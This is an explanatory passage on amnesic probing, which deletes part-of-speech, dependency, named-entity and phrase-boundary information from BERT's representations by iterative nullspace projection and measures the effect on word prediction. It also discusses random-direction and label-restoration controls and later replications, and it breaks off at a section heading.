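# Which linguistic information language models depend on: removing syntax, named entities and phrase boundaries

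## What does it mean for a language model to depend on linguistic information?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could fill a given place in it. Its developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve. Whatever it encodes about nouns, subjects or names arises during this training, not from grammar rules written by hand. Researchers can recover much of this information from the model's internal state, but that doesn't show that the model uses it to predict words. Amnesic probing tests this by deleting one kind of linguistic information from the internal state and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method in *When Bert Forgets How To POS* (2020), a study of Google's language model BERT, and published the final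 version as *Amnesic Probing* (2021).

### From text to predictions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens' vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) stress that these representations depend on context, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans.

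To make a prediction, the model multiplies the last layer's vector for the position in question by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The rest of the sentence can therefore affect the prediction only through this one vector, which makes the vector a natural place to intervene.

Most of the language models that people now chat with predict the next token from the tokens before it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead trained BERT to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. They picked 15% of the tokens in each training text at random and trained BERT to predict the originals. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. In "Maria lost the ___ maps in Lisbon", a next-token model can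 use only "Maria lost the", so a noun such as "keys" would be a sensible guess. BERT can also use "maps", which makes an adjective much more likely.

BERT-base, the version used in the amnesic experiments, has 12 layers, 768 numbers in each representation, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 110 million parameters (the numbers set during training). Llama 3, a later model that predicts the next word, has 405 billion parameters according to Jurafsky and Martin, more than three thousand times as many.

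Experimenters can query BERT in two ways. In the masked setting, they hide the word that BERT has to predict, as in most of its training. In the unmasked setting, they leave the word visible, so BERT only has to reproduce it. The unmasked setting matters because people who use BERT's representations for other purposes, such as finding names in documents, feed it complete sentences, as have most probing studies.

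### Six ways to label a word

Elazar and colleagues studied six properties, each of which gives every token in a sentence one label. The table shows all six for "Maria lost the old maps in Lisbon."

| Token | Coarse tag | Fine tag | Dependency label | Named-entity label | Phrase start | Phrase end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | NOUN | NNP (proper noun, singular) | nsubj (subject) | person | yes | yes |
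| lost | VERB | VBD (verb, past tense) | root (main verb) | none | yes | no |
| the | DET | DT (determiner) | det (determiner) | none | yes | no |
| old | ADJ | JJ (adjective) | amod (adjectival modifier) | none | no | no |
| maps | NOUN | NNS (noun, plural) | dobj (direct object) | none | no | yes |
| in | ADP | IN (preposition) | adpmod (prepositional modifier) | none | yes | no |
| Lisbon | NOUN | NNP (proper noun, singular) | adpobj (object of preposition) | place | yes | yes |
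| . | . | . (sentence-final punctuation) | p (punctuation) | none | no | yes |

The coarse part-of-speech tags come from *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset* (2011), which proposed twelve word classes meant to fit any language. NOUN covers both common and proper nouns, so "Maria" and "maps" get the same tag. The 45 fine tags split the classes further, separating proper nouns from common ones, singular from plural, and past tense from present. The coarse scheme has since grown, and *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech* (2026) uses the 17 classes of the current Universal Dependencies standard.

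A dependency label names the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. For example, "Maria" is the subject of "lost", and "Lisbon" is the object of "in". The labels in the table follow *Universal Dependency Annotation for Multilingual Parsing*, by McDonald, Nivre and colleagues. The BERT experiment took its tags and dependency labels from their treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed sentences. McDonald, Nivre and colleagues list 40 relations, while Elazar and colleagues count 41 classes, probably because the main verb depends on no other word and so needs its own label.

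The other three properties come from OntoNotes, a corpus with several layers of annotation. A named-entity label records whether a token belongs to a name and, if so, of what type. The two phrase-boundary properties are yes-or-no marks for whether a phrase begins, or ends, at a token. Elazar and colleagues specify only that the phrases follow the definitions of the Penn Treebank, an older corpus of English that draws phrases as nested brackets. A real OntoNotes tree in *Consistency in OntoNotes*, for example, has the noun phrase "state lines" inside the larger phrase "within state lines". The table counts every bracket:

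[[Maria] [lost [the old maps] [in [Lisbon]]] .]

"Old" is the only token with no bracket on either side.

These properties overlap a great deal. A token's fine tag usually determines its coarse tag. A determiner nearly always has the dependency label "det" and usually opens a phrase. A name is usually a proper noun. This overlap matters when someone claims to have removed one property and left the others alone.

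### What a probe can read

The standard way to find out whether a model's representations contain such a property is to train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this method. Researchers run labelled sentences through the model without changing it, and collect each token's representation and label. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the representation, and test it on tokens that were not in its training data.

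The simplest common choice is a linear probe. For each possible label, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and it picks the label with the highest total. With the 45 fine tags and BERT's 768 numbers, the probe has 45 × 768 = 34,560 weights. The representation is the probe's only input, so if the probe labels unfamiliar tokens far better than guessing would, the representation must contain something that varies with the label.

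Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes on BERT's unmasked representations, using 100,000 random tokens from each dataset. The majority share below is the score from always answering with the most frequent label.

| Property | Classes | Majority share (%) | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 11.44 | 76.00 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | 45 | 13.22 | 89.50 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 12 | 31.76 | 92.34 |
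| Named-entity label | 19 | 86.09 | 93.53 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 59.25 | 85.12 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 58.51 | 83.09 |

All six probes beat guessing, but comparing their raw accuracies is misleading. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, but 86% of tokens are not part of a name, so it gains only 7 points over always answering "none". The dependency probe has the lowest accuracy but gains almost 65 points. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) replicated part of this table in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They retrained the probes for dependency labels and both kinds of part-of-speech tag and got accuracies of 76.77%, 90.04% and 92.44%.

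A signal can contain information that its receiver doesn't use. Handwriting may reveal whether the writer is left-handed, but a postal worker reading an address has no use for that fact. Similarly, finding parts of speech in BERT doesn't show that BERT uses them to predict words, though many probing papers have drawn roughly that conclusion. Two experiments show that language models can contain information they don't use.

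### Probes can learn meaningless labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags at random and gave it to each occurrence of the word, whatever the context. "The" might be labelled a plural noun throughout, and "dog" a preposition. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can solve it only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary label.

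They ran the test on ELMo, a slightly older model than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the arbitrary version (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

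Hewitt and Liang drew random labels after ELMo had been trained, so ELMo could not have relied on them, yet a probe recovered them with over 90% accuracy. High probe accuracy therefore does not prove that a model uses a property, and it is not even clear proof that the model has worked out the property for itself. In the same study, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags when the part of the network that combines words with their context was untrained. In English, a word's identity is often enough to predict its part of speech, and a probe with enough capacity can learn the tags from it.

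Hewitt and Liang proposed reporting the gap between real and control accuracy, which they called selectivity, and preferring probes with a wide gap. (In amnesic probing, selectivity means how little an intervention disturbs the properties it does not target.) Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 widened the gap from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered real accuracy by a tenth of a point. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions penalising probes for memorising words, since knowing a word is a legitimate part of knowing its word class, and argues for more complex probes rather than the simpler ones Hewitt and Liang wanted.

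Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the answer to overly powerful probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to two much larger models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But the dispute is about what counts as encoding, and even a perfectly selective probe would show only what a representation contains, not whether the model depends on it.

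### Models encode properties that their task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, examined more directly whether models use a linguistic property, by building tasks in which that property could not help. They started with natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same in every example, so it carried no information about the right answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs with mixed tenses.

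They then probed both sets of models for tense. For one architecture, a recurrent network that averages its word-by-word states into one sentence vector, probing accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on mixed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object. Across four architectures and three properties, probing accuracy was never more than 2.7 points lower for models trained where the property could not help than for models trained where it might have.

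Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text and already encoded tense and number. When the models started with random vectors instead and were trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy for tense in the averaging network dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, probes detected the useless properties with above-chance accuracy, about as well as they did in the comparison models.

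An artificial task ruled out any remaining possibility that the detected information was useful in some hidden way. The models received pairs of strings made of the letters a and b and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings, regardless of the answer. A probe could still predict from the representation whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that models store it partly because they have spare capacity.

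None of these networks was a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and its successors, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work. The experiment also doesn't show that BERT ignores tense or word class. BERT's task is to predict words, and it would be odd if grammar didn't help with that. But the experiment provides one clear counterexample, which is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it.

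### Taking the information away

Changing a representation might show whether a model uses the information in it, even if reading the representation cannot. If a model uses word class to predict words, removing word class from the representation should make its predictions worse. In "Maria lost ___ old maps in Lisbon", the vector at the blank presumably favours words such as "the", "her" and "some". If it favours them partly because it contains a signal that a determiner belongs there, deleting that signal should make nouns and verbs more likely predictions. If the predictions don't change, the model was not relying on the signal, at least at that point in its computation.

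Elazar and colleagues divide a model into a part h, which produces the representation, and a part c, which turns the representation into a prediction, so that the prediction for an input x is c(h(x)). An amnesic intervention removes a property Z from h(x) and leaves c unchanged. In this sense, the model depends on Z if its predictions then get worse. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree and always relative to a task. For example, a model could depend on a property to predict words but not to judge whether a film review is favourable.

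Ravichander and colleagues had already pointed out that a model that keeps its accuracy while a property is suppressed evidently does not need that property, but that a loss of accuracy does not establish that the property was important. Any change to a representation can do damage, and deleting word class may also remove related information because the labels overlap so much. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues set out four conditions for showing that a model uses a property: a probe finds the property in the original representations, predictions get worse after its removal, they get worse by more than they do after a random deletion of the same size, and they recover when the experimenter supplies the missing labels.

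## How does amnesic probing remove information and measure the effect?

Elazar and colleagues run sentences through BERT, collect the last layer's representations, and train a probe to confirm that they encode a given linguistic property. They then delete the property, use new probes to check that it is gone, and have BERT predict words from the edited representations. BERT's weights don't change. An older approach, adversarial training, retrains the network until a second network can no longer read the property from it. Elazar and colleagues decided against this approach because they wanted to study the original model, and because earlier work had found that adversarial training leaves some of the information behind.

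Amnesic probing deletes information with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, originally designed INLP to remove gender or race from representations so that a program making hiring or loan decisions could not use them.

### Deleting one direction

Each BERT representation is a point with 768 coordinates, but two are enough to show the procedure. Suppose a probe tells nouns from verbs by multiplying the first coordinate by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results to get a noun score. A high score means "noun". The weights form a vector w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one and defines a direction. Moving a point along w changes its noun score, but moving it at right angles to w does not. The probe's nullspace is the set of vectors with a score of zero, which here is the line through the origin at right angles to w.

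To delete the direction, INLP subtracts from each representation h the part that lies along w:

Ph = h − (w · h)w, where P = I − wwᵀ

Here w · h is the noun score, I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and P is the projection onto the nullspace. For h = (2, 1), the calculation is:

w · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

Ph = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The noun score of the new vector is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so it has no component along w. Another token at (2.6, 1.8) has a noun score of 3, and the deletion also moves it to (0.8, −0.6). The two tokens differed only along w, so they are now identical and later layers cannot distinguish them.

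Many other operations would also bring the score to zero, but some, such as multiplying everything by zero, would destroy the whole representation. Ravfogel and colleagues chose this projection because it moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace. They also proved that it changes the distance between any two vectors by no more than the difference between their scores on the probe, so tokens with the same score stay as far apart as they were.

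A probe for more than two classes has one weight vector per class. With the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, INLP therefore deletes up to 12 directions at once. The probe then gives every token the same scores, so it predicts the same tag for all of them.

### Why the deletion takes many rounds

A property may still be readable after the projection makes one probe useless. Suppose that nouns in the example cluster around (2, 1) and verbs around (0, 0). The projection leaves the verbs centred on (0, 0) but moves the centre of the nouns to (0.8, −0.6). The clusters are closer together but still have different centres, so a new probe may be able to separate them along the remaining direction.

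INLP therefore trains a second probe on the edited vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats the process. The final projection keeps only the part of each vector that lies in the nullspace of every probe. In the two-dimensional example, the second round leaves nothing, so the noun–verb distinction is lost along with everything else the two coordinates encoded.

Real representations seem to spread a property over many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, one per word. They first deleted ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". A linear classifier could still tell male-associated from female-associated words with 80.7% accuracy. After ten rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 54.4%, close to guessing, and after 35 rounds it was 49.3%. However, a small neural network could still recover gender with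 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds, because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

For BERT, Elazar and colleagues used linear support vector machines as probes. These classifiers place the boundary between classes with the widest possible gap on both sides. The researchers stopped removing information when a new probe's accuracy on data held back from training was no more than one percentage point above the share of the most common class. For coarse tags, always answering "noun" gives 31.76% accuracy, so the limit was 32.76%.

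The table shows how many directions they deleted before reaching this point. Each round deletes one direction per class, or a single direction for a yes-or-no property, so dividing the total by the number deleted per round gives the number of rounds.

| Property | Classes | Rounds, unmasked | Directions, unmasked | Rounds, masked | Directions, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 18 | 738 | 20 | 820 |
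| Fine part-of-speech tag | 45 | 13 | 585 | 15 | 675 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 12 | 22 | 264 | 20 | 240 |
| Named-entity label | 19 | 7 | 133 | 5 | 95 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 35 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 22 | 52 | 52 |

Removing dependency labels deletes far more directions than removing phrase boundaries, mainly because dependency labels have more classes. In the unmasked representations, removing information about where phrases start took twice as many rounds as removing dependency labels, but each round deleted one direction instead of 41.

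The total of 820 is larger than the 768 dimensions, so some of the deleted directions must overlap. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the overlap in their replication by calculating the rank of the test data, which is the number of independent directions in which the representations vary. The rank was 739 before any deletion. When INLP deleted 779 directions to remove dependency labels from the unmasked representations, the rank fell by 629 to 110, which leaves BERT very little to predict words from. For coarse tags, INLP deleted 240 directions and the rank fell by 198.

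Later methods such as mean projection and LEACE delete much less, removing at most one direction per class in a single step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

### Predicting words from the edited vectors

The edited vector still has 768 numbers, so it fits exactly where the original was. To score a word, BERT multiplies the vector by that word's row in the output matrix, here called u. Removing a direction w changes the score from u · h to:

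u · Ph = u · h − (w · h)(w · u)

The change in a word's score is the product of w · h and w · u. The first is how strongly the representation points along w, which a probe can detect. The second is how much the word's score depends on that direction. If w · u is the same for every word in the vocabulary, all the scores shift by the same amount and the softmax function returns the same probabilities. A probe could then read the property perfectly from a representation even though the output matrix does not use it.

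Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "keys" with u = (1, 1) and "ran" with u = (1, 0), and the representation at the blank in "Maria lost her ___" is (2, 1). "Keys" scores 3 and "ran" scores 2, which gives "keys" a probability of 73%. Removing the noun direction changes the representation to (0.8, −0.6). "Keys" now scores 0.2 and "ran" scores 0.8, so the probability of "keys" falls to 35% and the model predicts the wrong word.

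Linear deletion suits the last layer because, as Elazar and colleagues said in a 2021 talk, the model only multiplies that layer's output by a matrix. If they delete a property from an earlier layer, later layers can combine the remaining numbers nonlinearly and may reconstruct some of the information that a linear probe could no longer find.

### Accuracy and divergence

The first measure of the effect is word-prediction accuracy, the percentage of tokens for which BERT's highest-scoring word is the original word. It is easy to interpret, but it only takes the top prediction into account. If the probability BERT assigns to the correct word "keys" falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy stays the same because "keys" is still the top prediction.

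The second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the whole probability distribution before and after the removal. If p(v) is the original probability of word v and q(v) is its probability after the removal, the divergence is:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It grows fastest when a word's probability drops from high to very low. In the two-word example, where BERT's probability for "keys" falls from 73% to 35%, the divergence is 0.29. A fall from 90% to 60% gives 0.23, even though accuracy doesn't change.

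Divergence measures how much BERT's predictions change, regardless of whether they get better or worse, because the formula doesn't include the correct word. It rises whether BERT replaces a wrong guess with the right one or with another wrong one. Elazar and colleagues average it over many tokens and report it alongside accuracy.

### Comparing with random directions

Deleting a few hundred directions would probably lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy whatever those directions encoded. To find out how much of the drop comes from deletion itself, Elazar and colleagues delete the same number of random directions instead and measure accuracy again. If the targeted deletion lowers accuracy more than the random one, they conclude that it removed directions that matter for word prediction.

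In the 2020 version of the paper, Elazar and colleagues wrote that if random deletion does about as much damage as removing a property, the property is not significant for the task. In the 2021 version, they conclude only that there is no evidence that the model uses it. The later wording is better because the comparison can fail to detect a property that the model does use.

The excess effect is the accuracy after the random deletion minus the accuracy after the targeted one. With the word left visible, BERT's accuracy was 94.12% before any deletion. Deleting 264 random directions reduced it to 89.65%, and deleting the 264 directions for coarse part-of-speech tags reduced it to 61.92%. The targeted deletion therefore lowered accuracy by 32.20 points and the random one by 4.47, an excess effect of 27.73 points.

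This calculation is uninformative when too many directions are deleted. Any 768 independent directions span BERT's entire space, so deleting 820 random ones, as the control for masked dependency labels requires, reduces every vector to zeros. BERT then scores every blank identically. Its accuracy was 4.67%, presumably because it predicted one common token everywhere, and accuracy after the targeted deletion was the same. The excess effect is therefore zero, but it would have been zero however much BERT relied on dependency labels, because the targeted deletion can't remove more information than the control did.

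The control can do more damage than the targeted deletion because random directions overlap less than the ones INLP finds. In the replication by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, deleting 779 directions for dependency labels left unmasked BERT with 8.74% accuracy, while deleting 779 random directions left it with 4.67%. For fine tags, the figures were 14.6% and 4.86%. They concluded that INLP could not establish a causal link for either property. The mismatch in rank is a likely reason, because the targeted deletion for dependency labels left 110 independent directions, whereas deleting 779 random directions should leave none.

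When only a few directions are deleted, the random deletion may be too mild a comparison. On average, one direction out of 768 accounts for 0.13% of the variance in the representations, but a direction that encodes something interesting tends to account for more. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that a learned direction accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. Deleting one learned direction therefore changed the vectors at least six times as much, by this measure, as deleting one random direction. Some of the extra damage from deleting a learned direction could come from the size of the deletion rather than the loss of the property.

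Other experiments match the size of the change instead of the number of directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) added a vector to a Qwen model's internal states to make it switch from English to Chinese. Chinese characters then made up 99.4% of its output, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length, so the size of the change can't explain the switch. Amnesic probing deletes directions instead of adding them, but it could use the same principle by comparing against random deletions that remove the same amount of variance.

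Elazar and colleagues also tried the control task of Hewitt and Liang, in which every word gets an arbitrary tag. They deleted the directions that probes used to predict these tags, which hurt BERT more than deleting random directions but less than deleting real linguistic properties. They argue that the task is a poor control here, because deleting those directions removes information about word identity, which BERT needs to predict words.

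### When a small deletion has no effect

A targeted deletion that doesn't reduce a model's performance is also hard to interpret. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested amnesic probing on a form of natural language inference where they knew which information a model should need. The model must decide whether one sentence implies another that differs in one noun phrase. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I did not see a dog" does not imply "I did not see an animal". The answer depends on how the two noun phrases are related in meaning and on whether the context preserves the direction of the inference or reverses it, as "not" does.

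One of these properties has three classes and the other has two, so INLP deleted few directions. Deleting the same number of random directions never affected accuracy, so any real effect should have been easy to see. But deleting both properties together raised one model's accuracy from 79.79% by only 0.32 points. By the usual reasoning, the model used neither property, even though the two properties determine the answer.

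Rozanova and colleagues then tried to delete the answer itself, by training the probes on whether the first sentence implied the second. In three of their five models, the deletion lowered a probe's accuracy at reading the answer by between 15 and 37 points. The 
accuracy of the models themselves fell by 16.53 points in one, fell by 1.57 in another and rose by 0.10 in the third. A model can't keep answering correctly without any information about the answer, so enough of it must have survived the deletion in the latter two. In the remaining two of the five models, probe accuracy hardly changed, so those results show little about removal.

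They think INLP removes too little when a property has few classes and the representation has many dimensions. They raise the same doubt about the original BERT experiments, where the two phrase-boundary properties have the fewest classes. They propose mnestic probing instead, which keeps only the directions that the probes found and measures how well the model performs with them.

### Giving the labels back

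The random-direction control accounts for the amount of information removed, but it can't show whether the targeted deletion also removed other information. To test this, Elazar and colleagues use a second control, in which they give BERT the correct labels after the deletion. If the deletion removed only the coarse tags, supplying them should restore BERT's performance.

The researchers create a vector of 32 numbers for each label, random at first, and attach the one for the token's correct label to the edited representation. The resulting 800 numbers no longer fit BERT's output matrix, so they extend the matrix with new random weights. They then train the label vectors and the output matrix to predict words, keeping the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy returns to its original level, the missing labels are enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the deletion must have removed something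 that the labels can't replace.

For coarse tags in the unmasked setting, attaching the labels and training further raised accuracy from 61.92% after the deletion to 97.26%, above the original 94.12%. Elazar and colleagues found that attaching the labels to unedited representations, with the same extra training, also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. A full recovery should therefore reach that higher level rather than just the original score, and the result for coarse tags roughly does.

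In the masked setting, the labels give BERT information it never had. In "Maria lost the ___ maps", BERT can predict that the hidden word is an adjective, but the correct label confirms this and rules out every noun and verb. With the coarse labels returned, accuracy was 66.49%, almost ten points above the original 56.98%. Some of that gain could be offsetting a loss of other information, so a score above the original is weaker evidence here that the deletion removed nothing else.

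The extra training creates a similar difficulty, because the new output matrix may learn to use parts of the representation that the original one ignored. Any recovery in performance would then not be evidence of what the original model relied on. Elazar and colleagues accept that a deletion could remove unrelated properties and that BERT could still make up for the loss once it has the labels.

Neither control can separate properties that nearly always occur together. Suppose BERT relies on the dependency label "det" to predict words such as "the" and makes no direct use of part-of-speech tags. Removing information about the tags would also remove most of the information about "det", because almost every determiner has that label. Accuracy would fall more than it does when random directions are removed. Returning the correct tags would restore accuracy, because the tag "determiner" is almost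 as informative as the label "det". Part of speech would therefore pass both controls, even though BERT was using the dependency label.

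## How much does BERT's word prediction suffer when each kind of information is removed?

When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech or named-entity information from BERT's last layer, its word-prediction accuracy fell much more than when they deleted the same number of random directions. Deleting phrase boundaries made little or no difference. Deleting dependency labels lowered accuracy the most, but deleting as many random directions lowered it nearly as much, so this result tells us little about the labels themselves. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues re-tested dependency labels and both kinds of part-of-speech tag in 2025, but they could not get the data for named entities or phrase boundaries, so those figures come from the 2021 experiment alone.

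### Two collections of text

The dependency labels and part-of-speech tags cover articles from a single newspaper. McDonald and colleagues created the English part of their treebank by running the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank through a conversion program, producing 43,948 sentences and about 1.05 million tokens. The named-entity labels and phrase boundaries come from OntoNotes, which is more varied. *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, 2013) lists 625,000 words of English news, 300,000 of web text, 200,000 each of broadcast news and broadcast conversation, and 120,000 of telephone conversation, as well as text from the Bible.

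Elazar and colleagues used uncased BERT-base, which converts all text to lower case, so it can't recognise a name by its capital letter. BERT's accuracy before any deletion differs slightly between the two collections, so accuracy after deleting a property needs comparing with the original accuracy on the same collection.

### With the word visible

In the unmasked setting, BERT receives the sentence "Maria lost the old maps in Lisbon" and must predict "maps" at that word's position. The table gives its accuracy before any deletion, after deleting random directions, after deleting the property, and after restoring the correct labels and retraining the output matrix.

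| Property | Directions deleted | Original accuracy (%) | Random deletion (%) | Targeted deletion (%) | Labels returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Named-entity label | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
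| Phrase start | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

BERT normally reproduces about 94% of the words. This falls to 7% without linearly readable dependency labels and to 12% without fine-grained part-of-speech tags. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowers its accuracy by about a third, and removing named-entity labels lowers it by about a ninth.

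Removing phrase boundaries seems to make no clear difference to BERT's accuracy, which rises by 0.21 points when the starts are removed and 0.32 when the ends are. Elazar and colleagues conclude that this information slightly harms prediction at the last layer. That seems too strong, because a rise of 0.21 points is about two tokens in a thousand and they report no margin of error. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

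Deleting phrase boundaries did no damage, so the 97% or so in the last column of their rows represents full recovery after the extra training. Named entities and coarse tags come close to that level, which suggests that deleting them removed little else that BERT needed.

With fine tags, accuracy reaches only 92.68%, almost five points lower than with coarse tags. A token's fine tag usually determines its coarse tag, so fine tags should help BERT at least as much as coarse ones. Deleting 585 directions must therefore have destroyed other information too. With dependency labels, the shortfall is over 20 points. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion also removed unrelated features, and attribute this partly to the large number of directions.

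### Subtracting the damage from deletion itself

BERT's accuracy falls only slightly when it loses up to about a third of its dimensions at random, but it falls sharply by the time three-quarters are gone. Deleting 133 of the 768 dimensions lowers accuracy by 1.44 points, and deleting 264 lowers it by 4.47. Deleting 585 lowers it by 37.65 points, and deleting 738 lowers it by 81.81. Dependency labels and fine tags have so many classes that removing them deletes enough dimensions to lower accuracy sharply, almost regardless of which dimensions they are.

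The excess effect subtracts the random damage from the total:

| Property, word visible | Total drop (points) | Drop from random deletion (points) | Excess effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 87.07 | 81.81 | 5.26 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | 81.81 | 37.65 | 44.16 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 32.20 | 4.47 | 27.73 |
| Named-entity label | 10.86 | 1.44 | 9.42 |
| Phrase start | −0.21 | 0.25 | −0.46 |
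| Phrase end | −0.32 | 0.14 | −0.46 |

Dependency labels drop from first to fourth, behind fine tags, coarse tags and named entities, so the 87-point figure is a poor measure of how much BERT relies on them.

But the 5.26-point excess effect is no better a guide to how much BERT depends on dependency labels, because the experiment left little room for a larger one. An emptied vector scores 4.67%, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got the same figure when they deleted 779 random directions with the word visible or 900 with it hidden. The random control for dependency labels had already lowered accuracy to 12.31%, so BERT had only 7.64 points left to lose, and the targeted deletion removed 5.26 of them. The excess effect would be small even if BERT depended heavily on dependency labels.

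The control figure of 12.31% is also uncertain. Rozanova and colleagues criticise the original study for relying on a single random baseline. In their own experiments on natural language inference, they kept a few random directions and deleted the rest, and accuracy varied widely depending on which directions they kept. Even with three directions left, a model could match its original accuracy or fall far below it. Deleting 738 random directions from BERT leaves 30, so a different random selection might well have given a different figure. In the 2025 replication, the excess effect for dependency labels was negative.

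The same worry applies much less to coarse tags and named entities. Their controls leave more than 500 directions in place and lower BERT's score by only a few points, so an unlucky draw is unlikely to explain gaps of 28 and 9 points.

### With the word hidden

Reproducing a visible word is an odd test of grammatical knowledge, because BERT could in principle copy the word without working out its role in the sentence. When the word is masked, BERT cannot copy it.

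Probes can still predict all six properties of a word from these representations when the word itself is masked. Their accuracy is 71.19% for the dependency label, 78.32% for the fine tag, 84.40% for the coarse tag and 90.68% for the named-entity label. Compared with the unmasked setting, accuracy falls most for fine tags, by 11 points. Accuracy for phrase boundaries is as high as before, at 85.53% for starts and 83.21% for ends.

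| Property | Directions deleted | Original accuracy (%) | Random deletion (%) | Targeted deletion (%) | Labels returned (%) | Excess effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 | 0.00 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | 675 | 56.98 | 24.69 | 6.01 | 59.51 | 18.68 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 240 | 56.98 | 54.55 | 33.28 | 66.49 | 21.27 |
| Named-entity label | 95 | 57.71 | 56.88 | 48.39 | 60.35 | 8.49 |
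| Phrase start | 35 | 57.71 | 57.46 | 56.89 | 60.97 | 0.57 |
| Phrase end | 52 | 57.71 | 57.27 | 56.19 | 60.80 | 1.08 |

Deleting 820 directions from a 768-dimensional vector removes all its information, whatever those directions encode, so the row for dependency labels provides no evidence about how much BERT relies on them. Elazar and colleagues note under their table that this deletion removed all information.

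Accuracy partly recovered, to 20.46%, because the retrained output matrix could still use the grammatical relation label, the only information left in the vector. It could learn, for example, to predict "the" for every determiner and a comma for every punctuation mark. The figure measures how often someone could guess a word from its grammatical relation alone, and doesn't reflect how BERT normally predicts it.

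The accuracy after each round of deletion, which Elazar and colleagues plotted for the masked setting, is slightly better evidence. They report that accuracy consistently fell much more steeply when the deleted directions came from probes than when they were random. For dependency labels, this gap can only have appeared in the earlier rounds, before the deletions had used up most of the vector space. It suggests that the first directions the probes found mattered to word prediction. But a probe could still recover some dependency information at that stage, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of removing all of it.

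### Fine tags behind coarse tags

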